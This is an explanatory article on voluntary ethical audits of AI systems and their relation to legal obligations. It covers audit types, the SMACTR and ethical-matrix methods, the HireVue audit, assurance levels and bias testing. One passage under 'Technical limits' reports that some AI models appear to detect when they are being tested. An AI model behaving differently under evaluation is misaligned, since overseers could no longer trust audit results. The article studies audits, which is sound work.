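# Voluntary Ethical Audits and Legal Obligations for AI Systems

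## What ethical audits and legal obligations are

An ethical audit of artificial intelligence (AI) is a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated moral principles that go beyond the law's requirements. Researchers often call it an "ethics-based audit". A legal obligation is a duty set by law that a public authority or court can enforce, for instance by fining a company that ignores it. Both now apply to software that sorts job applications, supports medical decisions or places advertisements. Companies, regulators and researchers disagree about how the two should relate. Some think voluntary audits can address harms that binding rules miss, while others fear that these audits will be used as a reason not to write binding rules.

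### What makes a check an audit

Outside AI, "audit" has a fairly settled meaning. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor collects objective evidence and compares it with requirements. ISO calls these requirements the audit criteria, while writers on AI usually call them the baseline, meaning the principles, standards or rules against which an auditor judges the subject of an audit. Without a baseline, a specialist can describe how a system behaves but has no grounds for saying that it falls short.

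Audits differ from the risk and impact assessments that many companies carry out. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), these assessments are typically internal, whereas an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, add that impact assessments are open-ended inquiries into what a system will do to people, while an audit compares a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations. The audit's narrower question is easier to answer, but it can leave out downstream consequences.

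The term "audit" is used more loosely in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on audits of how AI components work together and finds ambiguous terms throughout. Nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Exercises described as AI audits often lack features that are taken for granted in aviation, such as an independent outside auditor and a traceable procedure under a recognised standard. The review covers one branch of the field, and its searches ended in late 2024, but the complaint about terminology is common elsewhere too.

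*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, as a combination of verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Under this definition, an audit depends on deep access to information that the company does not publish.

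### Who carries it out

In an internal audit, a unit of the organisation checks the system. The AI ethics teams of technology companies can fill this role, provided they work independently of the managers who run the product. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the system checks it. Conventional auditing also recognises a second-party audit, in which a customer or other business partner examines a supplier, usually to see whether it has kept to a contract.

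When a company hires a consultancy to examine its own AI, the audit can be labelled first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on the definition used. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call it a third-party audit, while others would not count it as external oversight because the company pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, classes hired contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. ISO treats an audit done on the organisation's behalf as a first-party, or internal, audit. A company's statement that a third party audited its system therefore means little unless the company also discloses who paid and what the auditor could see.

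### Who compels the audit, and what baseline it uses

Debates about voluntary audits tend to confuse who compels the audit (nobody, a business partner through a contract, or the law) with which criteria the auditor applies. General auditing practice treats these as separate questions. The draft of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* has separate entries for the criteria and the "audit client", the person or body that requests the audit, who may be a regulator, a contracting party or the organisation itself. The published edition (2026) lists both an organisation's own policies and statutory requirements as possible criteria.

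*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, sorts baselines for AI audits into ethical principles, technical specifications and legal requirements. Pairing these with the three sources of compulsion gives nine combinations. Most of the examples below come from that review.

| | Moral principles | Technical standards | Legal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody compels it** | AstraZeneca hired an auditor in 2021 to compare its use of AI with its published ethics principles | Researchers tested how accurately recruitment software predicts personality | Researchers checked Facebook's ad delivery against political advertising law and found violations |
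| **A contract compels it** | A public buyer demands a bias check on facial recognition software (proposal) | A government demands a safety and security audit before it buys a frontier system (proposal) | A buyer demands proof that a supplier's system complies with privacy law (hypothetical) |
| **A law compels it** | New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring software | The EU and the US hold AI in medical devices to specific performance standards | EU law requires a conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems before sale |

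The middle row has the least support. Raji and colleagues mention that legislative proposals on facial recognition have considered bias checks in public purchasing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their procurement. Neither work names a signed contract. The New York example also doesn't entirely fit its column, since unequal treatment of groups is a concern of discrimination law as well as morals. Mökander regards the three baselines as a continuum. An auditor who wants to show legal compliance usually needs technical measurements, and few people would call a system ethical if it were unlawful or did not work.

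Even so, the table shows that the contrast between "voluntary" and "legal" hides a lot. An audit is voluntary if no law requires the organisation to undergo it, and this definition covers everything in the first two rows. A supplier that must pass an audit to win a government contract has volunteered only in this legal sense. Outside researchers who test a system from its inputs and outputs may not need the company's agreement, and they can use the law as their baseline.

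Much of the criticism of voluntary audits concerns self-directed audits, a narrower category in which the audited organisation chooses the scope, the baseline, the auditor and what to publish. AstraZeneca's audit has at least two of these features, since the company wrote the principles and contracted the auditor. A voluntary audit need not have any of them. For example, a company could volunteer for an audit in which outside bodies write the baseline and appoint the auditor.

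A company keeps some influence over an audit even when the law requires it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the developers must write, publish and carry out their own safety frameworks. The company therefore hires the auditor and writes part of the text that its compliance depends on.

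### Hard ethics, soft ethics and "post-compliance"

The idea that moral principles can serve as a separate baseline alongside the law owes much to a distinction made by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) uses "hard ethics" for the moral reasoning about rights, duties and responsibilities that shapes the law when people draft new regulations or challenge existing ones. His examples are the arguments that helped dismantle apartheid in South Africa and those behind Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay women and men equally.

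Soft ethics covers the same moral ground, but it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond the existing rules, without trying to change or get round them. Floridi later gave the example of paying employees more than the legal minimum. He compares regulation to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not which are good. He adds that in soft ethics "ought implies may", so it recommends only conduct that the law already permits. For this reason, he calls it "post-compliance ethics".

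*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) also treats ethical auditing as concerned with what an organisation should do beyond existing regulation, which is why the literature calls it a "post-compliance" mechanism. "Post" here means that the audit takes legal compliance as a minimum and examines the choices that remain. The audit can still begin while engineers are designing the system. Many of those choices involve value conflicts, in which two legitimate aims cannot both be fully met. For example, a public service that uses more personal data may fit people's needs better but protect their privacy less, and the law may permit several ways of balancing the two. Mökander and Floridi regard such conflicts as fundamentally political and do not expect an audit to settle them. They hope that an audit will bring the conflict into the open and lead to a resolution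 that the organisation can at least defend in public.

The post-compliance idea rests on two assumptions, and neither always holds. The first, which Floridi states explicitly, is that the law is already morally sound. He thinks soft ethics belongs in the European Union, and that relying on it would be a mistake where governments disregard human rights or where hard ethics is needed to change the rules. In 2018 he put the United States in the last group, which makes it awkward to use his distinction to defend voluntary audits of American companies.

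It also assumes that people know where compliance ends. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, faced a public backlash in 2020 after investigations revealed that it had scraped billions of images from social media without users' consent. Mökander uses the case to show that a company can violate people's expectations even when it is unclear whether the company broke the law. Yet Clearview faced legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union, and a settlement barred it from selling its technology to private companies in the US. A question that seems to be about ethics beyond the law may be a legal question that no court has answered yet.

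An ethical audit is easily confused with a code of conduct or with certification. A code of conduct states what an organisation intends to do, while an audit gathers evidence on whether the organisation does it, so an audit needs a code, or something like one, as its baseline. Certification ends in an official document in which a third party attests that a product or organisation has reached a certain status. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in a list of findings that only the company's managers read.

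Some researchers would drop the word "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance", because "audit" suggests a punitive inspection after something has gone wrong, whereas "assurance" suggests continuing and possibly voluntary improvement. The choice of word is not neutral, because participants in the debate disagree about whether audits should be able to punish.

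### Three ancestors

AI auditing borrows from older practices with different purposes, and Mökander traces it to three of them.

Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act. The Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements, because shareholders needed a way to hold professional managers to account. Organisations that certified independent accountants soon followed. Auditors originally checked past transactions against a fixed baseline. From the 1980s they also examined how a company managed its risks and advised it on improvements.

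Workplace safety audits go back to the dangerous factories of industrial Britain, where workers formed unions and demanded better conditions. A safety auditor checks a business's practices against both its own policies and the law, so a single audit uses a voluntary and a legal baseline. Auditors rely on checklists and interviews, and they examine an organisation's safety culture as well as its machinery, because most accidents in engineered systems arise from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken parts. Safety audits can decline into box-ticking that leaves people feeling safer than they are.

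Social scientists use "audit study" differently, to mean a type of field experiment they have run since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination. In a well-known example from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were alike except for the names. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied a similar approach to AI in 2018 and showed that systems that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

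These traditions have different aims. Financial auditors look for fraud, but they mainly provide reassurance; the accounting scholar Michael Power called their work a "ritual of verification". Researchers who run audit studies of discrimination mostly want to expose injustice, and they do not ask the employer's permission. Mökander finds the same split in AI between collaborative audits that offer assurance and adversarial audits that expose harms. If both auditors have equal access, a clean result from a collaborative audit is weaker evidence than one from an adversarial audit, because the collaborative auditor has less reason to look for problems. But access is seldom equal, and outsiders often cannot see the code, data or internal decisions that would explain what they find.

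### Three positions

Three views follow on how ethical audits and the law should fit together.

- **Voluntary audits alongside the law:** companies should submit to ethical audits by choice, because the law cannot settle every value conflict or keep pace with every new system, and the audits add to legal duties without replacing them.
- **Binding obligations first:** legislators should set enforceable duties before anyone relies on ethical audits, because a company that picks its own baseline and its own auditor can look responsible without changing what it does.
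- **Audits that the law requires or supervises:** governments should make audits compulsory, or at least approve the standards and discipline the auditors, so that expert scrutiny of AI has public authority behind it.

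## How an ethical audit of an AI system is designed

All three positions assume that an audit can produce reliable findings. Whether it does depends heavily on decisions made before testing, such as which principles to apply and what the auditor may see. Auditors have no agreed way of making these decisions. In 2024, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* found no consensus on how to perform an AI audit. In September 2026, the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of the most powerful models.

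### From principles to evidence

An ethical audit needs a baseline set of principles that the organisation can defend to the people its system affects. A company can write its own, as AstraZeneca did, or adopt a public set such as the OECD's. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued statements of AI principles. Most of these statements converge on doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice, and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. These principles are broad enough that a company can pick whichever interpretation its product already satisfies, which critics call "ethics shopping". This is harder to do if the company publishes the baseline and its reasons for choosing it before the auditor starts.

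The designer then sets the scope. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the auditing consultancy ORCAA, starts with a single use of a system. She writes in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023) that the auditor has to know who uses the algorithm, on whom, and to make what decisions. Image-recognition software that is harmless when it sorts pictures of cats is dangerous when it looks for tumours. A narrow scope makes the audit's questions answerable, but readers may draw conclusions about things the audit didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a company protects its public interface well but overlook the poorly guarded servers that hold the model.

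The hardest part is usually turning a principle, such as fairness, into a question that can be checked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by ORCAA's staff, considers a résumé-screening tool that gives men higher average scores than women. The gap might be justified if the men who applied had more relevant experience, so ORCAA compares men and women who are alike in the factors that an employer may legitimately consider. Someone still has to decide which factors are legitimate. American mortgage lenders rely on credit scores, but these scores have long rewarded mortgage payments while mostly ignoring rent, which favours groups that have had better access to home ownership. Colorado's insurance regulator also had to choose factors when it drafted rules for life insurers with ORCAA's help. It proposed letting insurers account for the type and size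 of the policy and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use before comparing prices across races.

Definitions of fairness can also be incompatible. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that advances exactly those 80 people treats equally qualified applicants alike, but it selects women at 60% of the men's rate. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to turn away qualified men or advance unqualified women. An auditor can measure both kinds of fairness, but the tool cannot satisfy both, so the baseline has to specify which takes priority.

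The auditor also needs a rule for deciding when a measured difference counts as a failure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the hiring tool treats equally qualified men and women alike, and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter threshold for rejection means that the auditor wrongly fails fewer fair tools but passes more unfair ones. Presuming that the tool is unfair would shift the burden to the company. Statistics can show the consequences of each choice, but choosing between them is a moral or political matter.

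The auditor's level of access limits what an audit can find out. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. Cen and Alur consider this the minimum, because it doesn't expose trade secrets, still works after the company rebuilds the model, and yields evidence that clearly concerns the system itself. Black-box access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model. Auditors also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done.

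While gathering evidence, the auditor has to keep a record that lets someone else trace each finding back to its source. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Even the redacted version is of little use unless it states the audit's baseline, its scope and the access the auditor had. Follow-up requires a list of repairs, a person responsible for each, and a later check that the repairs worked.

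### What different audits can verify

Writers on AI auditing commonly distinguish three kinds of audit by what the auditor examines.

| | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functionality audit** | The system's purpose and the rationale for its decisions | Whether there is a defensible reason to decide in this way | How the system behaves in practice |
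| **Code audit** | The source code | Whether the program does what its designers specified, and which inputs it uses | A bad specification, or patterns that a model has learned from data |
| **Impact audit** | The effects of the system's outputs | Which harms occur, how severe and common they are, and who suffers them | Why the harms occur, and harms that are slow or indirect |

A code audit of hiring software could confirm that the program never reads an applicant's race, but it would not rule out discrimination, because the program might rely on a postcode or school closely associated with race. An impact audit would detect the resulting gap in selection rates but might not trace it to the postcode. Neither would establish whether the employer had good reason to think the program's scores predict how well people work, which requires a third kind of audit. A company that publishes only one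 of the three leaves the other questions open.

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In a process audit, the auditor reads documents and interviews staff to learn how an organisation builds and governs AI. In a technical audit, the auditor tests the system itself. A process audit can establish that someone at the company is responsible for addressing bias and can stop a release, but a company that follows good procedures can still build a harmful product. A technical audit measures what the product does, but only for the version and cases the auditor tested.

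### A common procedure and seven criteria

Most early frameworks for ethics-based auditing converge on a procedure built around impact assessment. It has eight steps:

1. Describe the purpose of the system.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including how the system uses data and who is involved.
4. Assess the system's impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
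5. Evaluate whether the benefits, and the risks that remain after mitigation, justify using the system.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is.
7. Document the results and the reasoning behind them.
8. Review the assessment periodically and feed the lessons back.

The fifth step requires the most moral judgment, and the procedure has no formula for it. The order of the steps also matters, because an auditor who sets the criteria at step 2 may find a harm at step 4 that none of them covers and will then have to revise the baseline.

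The researchers who compared these frameworks in 2021 also proposed seven criteria for a good audit procedure. It should be:

- **holistic**, treating the system as part of the organisation and society around it;
- **traceable**, with assigned responsibilities and documented decisions;
- **accountable**, so that unethical conduct leads to proportionate sanctions;
- **strategic**, aligning ethical values with the organisation's policies and incentives;
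- **dialectic**, meaning that auditor and company work through the questions together;
- **continuous**, monitoring effects over time;
- **a driver of redesign**, so that findings change the system.

The researchers describe these criteria as aspirational and do not expect any audit to meet them all at once. Two of them, that an audit be dialectic and that it be backed by sanctions, conflict because staff will speak more freely to an auditor who acts as a partner, but less freely if what they reveal can lead to sanctions. A voluntary audit can easily be dialectic, but it is hard to see who would impose sanctions unless the company does so itself or a contract provides for them.

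### SMACTR, an audit from inside the company

SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, is an internal audit for products that have not yet launched. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, explain it through two projects at a fictional consultancy. The projects are a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse.

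During scoping, the auditors confirm which principles apply, study similar products and ask who might get hurt. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. At this stage, the photo booth appears to risk little more than inconvenience or disappointed customers, while a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

During mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for what and interview the people who build the system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which a team works out in advance how a design could fail and with what consequences. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, while missed cases would leave children in danger. Choosing which error to tolerate more is a value judgment that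 cannot be made from accuracy figures. The photo booth is also riskier than it first seemed, since it may not work for people with autism or people whose culture has different norms about smiling.

In the third stage, the auditors collect the project's documentation. They look for model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and datasheets, which describe the datasets it uses. If documents are missing, the auditors can require the product team to write them. According to the smile detector's datasheet, about 78% of the faces in its dataset belong to people aged 45 or under.

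The auditors then test the system by trying to provoke the failures they have predicted. They might give the screening tool a varied set of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead once the team has retrained the model on more varied faces and switched the automatic trigger off by default. The consultancy may delay or cancel the screening tool.

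An audit of this kind can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, and the auditors have access that outsiders usually lack. But both projects are fictional, so the paper illustrates the method without showing that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues also concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests. SMACTR does not specify how much worse a classifier can work for one group than for another and still pass the audit.

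### The ethical matrix, applied to a hiring tool

SMACTR judges a system against the company's declared principles, so a harm that those principles do not mention can easily get less attention. The ethical matrix instead starts with the people a system affects. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, the original version of the ORCAA article in MIT Sloan Management Review, traces the idea to a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

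The auditor first defines the use case and gives each group of stakeholders with different concerns its own row in a grid. Representatives of each group then explain, in plain language, how the system could fail or benefit them, and their answers become the columns. Each cell shows how one concern affects one group. The auditor colours a cell red if the group could suffer grave harm or if the system would break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow if the worry is less serious, and green if the system serves the group without raising concern. The ratings reflect how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly.

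ORCAA used the matrix in April and May 2020 to audit a tool from HireVue, which sells hiring software. Applicants for early-career jobs answered interview questions on camera and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored the applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and willingness to learn. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists interviews with HireVue's own teams, one of its clients, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, but none with individual applicants.

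ORCAA's public report describes the stakeholders' concerns but does not include the completed grid. A simplified version might look like this, with illustrative ratings for a tool that has not yet had any repairs:

| | Scores differ between groups | The format disadvantages some people | Applicants opt out or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minority applicants** | Red: they unfairly lose jobs, and the law forbids it | Yellow: the software may handle their answers differently | Yellow: they may leave before anyone considers them |
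| **Neuro-atypical applicants** | Red: a gap may exist that nobody has the data to detect | Red: a confusing question or game may cost them the job | Yellow: they may not know that they can ask for an alternative |
| **Employer** | Red: it risks breaking discrimination law | Yellow: it may reject good candidates | Yellow: it chooses from a smaller pool |
| **HireVue** | Red: it cannot responsibly sell the tool | Yellow: it has to redesign questions and games | Yellow: clients may lose confidence |

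ORCAA and HireVue used their grid to decide which concerns would be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder, then listed tasks for each. The main fairness risk was score gaps between groups. HireVue already compared groups' pass rates using the impact ratio, and it did not release an assessment if the gap was both large and statistically significant. It also removed variables that correlated strongly with race, gender or age, unless they were good predictors of the outcome. That exception puts accuracy ahead of fairness, and a different auditor might have questioned it. Disability and religion were harder to test for because employers often do not collect the necessary data.

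The concern about format during the audit prompted an analysis of the videos that HireVue's software set aside for a human to score. The software set aside about 5% of videos because they contained too little speech or were inaudible, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. This made the treatment more equal, but the affected applicants were not necessarily better off, since a human reviewer might have judged a short answer more generously than the algorithm did.

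HireVue's records suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. HireVue could not tell from the records who had left before starting, so it planned a survey of job-seekers.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias after checking whether the algorithm's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It did not check whether the scores predict job performance. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) presents a different matrix for auditing hiring systems, which identifies the assumptions meant to justify using such systems at all. An auditor using it would have to ask whether a video interview can reveal someone's adaptability.

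Of the seven criteria, the HireVue audit did best on dialogue and redesign and worse on accountability and continuity. HireVue chose the use case, although ORCAA encouraged it to pick a challenging one. ORCAA also accepted the company's word on which repairs were complete.

### The criterion audit

The ethical matrix is good at identifying concerns, but a list of concerns and planned repairs does not show outsiders whether a system passed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out the criterion audit, a third-party audit that ends in a verdict. The framework draws on financial auditing and has four requirements: the auditor must apply standardised, public criteria; the purpose must be to measure compliance with a defined set of norms, such as a regulation; auditors must have accredited training; and at least part of the result must be public.

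The auditor first learns how the system works and studies its context. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, and might inspect communication logs or watch the company's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed.

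The framework's worked example is a set of 14 criteria for hiring software, written for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern statistics, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The criteria are more specific than most ethical principles. For example, a company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer, and name someone who is accountable for bias and has real influence over changes to the product. Findings in one section can affect what the auditor checks in another. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the statistics account for who reaches that page.

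Under this version of the method, the company runs the tests and the auditor judges their quality. The reason given in the framework is that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to criticise their own work. This arrangement is also cheaper if the company already has an internal audit team, whose SMACTR documents could serve as evidence. The paper's authors, who all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, acknowledge a greater risk of rubber-stamping because the auditor mostly sees what the company has chosen to produce. They also warn that firms could reverse-engineer the criteria to game the process.

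The quality of a criterion audit is limited by its criteria. Almost any company can satisfy criteria that are too vague, while overly narrow ones reduce the audit to a checklist. The method is awkward for an ethical audit because a principle such as "respect human autonomy" must be translated into observable conditions before the auditor can issue a verdict, and it may lose some of its moral meaning in the process.

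### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 for audits of safety and security at frontier AI developers. A level describes how much confidence an audit justifies in its conclusions, so an audit at a high level of assurance could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

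| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
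| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
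| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Only the first level was feasible at the time of the proposal. The second required standard methods and better protection for trade secrets, and the dates for the upper two depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

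Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but the auditor has to assume that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some other industries would not call this an audit. The same reasoning applies outside frontier AI. ORCAA's work for HireVue gives fairly strong evidence about the company's test procedures and much weaker evidence about the repairs, which nobody outside the company had checked.

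### Technical limits

Even an auditor with excellent access tests a system under conditions that differ from those of actual use. People use software in ways its designers did not intend, and the data it processes may differ from its training data. Companies can also design products to do well in tests, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that lowered its cars' exhaust emissions during official checks. Some AI models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

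Auditors can also only test for harms that somebody has thought of. Interviewing a wider range of stakeholders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A lack of expertise can limit an audit too. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without a counterpart "can't be audited", and few organisations can assemble such a team.

Developers constantly change AI models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. A yearly review may be enough for a company's safety culture, but a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and fast-changing behaviour needs automated monitoring. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse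 when they no longer hold. For this to work, auditors and companies would have to agree on how large a change requires a new audit, which they have not done.

O'Neil compares this kind of monitoring to the cockpit of an aeroplane. Engineers inspect a plane before it takes off, but the pilot still needs instruments during the flight. For a hiring tool, the instruments might show selection rates by group and the share of applicants who give up, with a red line at the largest gap that the baseline allows. An outside auditor can read them only while the company provides access to the live system, and a company that volunteered for the audit can withdraw that access at any time.

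## The case for voluntary ethical audits alongside the law

Luciano Floridi, Jakob Mökander and their colleagues argue that voluntary ethical audits can complement the law, because even a good law leaves some moral questions open. They defend these audits even though a company can end one whenever it likes, which may make them look like a weak safeguard.

### The argument and its premises

A parliament cannot examine every AI system, so it sets minimum duties for classes of systems. The European Commission took this approach in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as described in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021). The proposal banned a few uses outright, placed strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, and placed few duties or none on everything else. The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this last group.

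Another argument for voluntary audits is that some harms fall outside the regulated classes or depend on how an organisation uses a system. Mökander and colleagues noted that the 2021 list left out military uses, health research and the setting of insurance premiums, and they warned that any detailed list might be obsolete by the time the law took effect. The final Act, adopted in 2024, did add life and health insurance pricing, so legislators can close a gap once someone points it out. But the list still has some odd boundaries. It includes software that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, while its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A welfare office and a bank may therefore have different duties for software that makes similar mistakes. Harm also depends on local use, since a false alarm that leads to a phone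 call does much less damage than one that stops someone's income.

A company can often choose among several legal options that favour different values. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold for a fraud detector is deciding how many honest people to inconvenience for each fraudster caught, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral decision. The last premise is that an audit can make this choice visible, so that managers have to justify it and other people can dispute their reasons.

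If the premises hold, a voluntary audit can add something even where the law is sound and companies obey it. Mökander and Floridi make this conditional on governments keeping the ultimate power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies that carry out the audits. They say that a shift of power from courts to private actors "must be resisted". They also worry that overly strict laws would stifle innovation and lose legitimacy.

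The AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, but Mökander and colleagues criticised the 2021 proposal for not explaining whether anyone would check that companies follow them, an omission that invites ethics washing. They point out that a company may be free to decide whether to adopt a code and still have a duty to show that it follows the code it has announced. The strongest case for voluntary audits therefore does not support letting companies audit themselves.

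The case for voluntary audits also depends on companies having a reason to volunteer. Mökander and colleagues suggest that audits help companies manage legal and financial risks, improve their public image and gain an advantage over competitors. These incentives are strongest when customers or journalists are likely to notice a problem, and weaker when the harm is hard to see or falls on people who are not the company's customers, such as welfare applicants.

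### Bias outside the regulated uses

Laws on AI bias concentrate on areas such as hiring and education. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines AI agents for bias in the rest of daily life. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for people, such as shopping or booking appointments.

The researchers took 268 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. They paired each activity with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 characters from each social group, and each character chose an option. The researchers kept the scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly.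 Otherwise, the model could rewrite it up to three times. Two researchers also removed scenarios that made no sense or revealed which kind of group was being tested.

This left 506 cases, covering all 17 of the survey's areas of life. In one case, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every other character did. In another, all the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. The researchers reran 306 cases on two other models, and the groups' choices followed the same order in 92.8% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max.

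These figures do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it and tried again when they did not find it. Chance is still unlikely to explain most of the cases. With four attempts at the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a "significant" difference in roughly 19% of pairings, but the researchers kept 506 cases from 804 pairings.

It is less clear how much harm the bias would do. The researchers told the model each character's identity, whereas a real agent might have to guess its user's identity, and some of the choices tested, such as where to get a name tag, hardly matter. Alexander and colleagues worry more about small differences that add up. Across 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels of communication 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent with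 this tendency might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, and phone a clinic instead of booking online. Its user would then have fewer records to rely on in a later dispute.

In the second half of the study, 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose which one deserved a review more, making 8,010 choices in total. When different people compared the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Their combined choices still ranked 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, about 17 cases in total fell clearly above or below average.

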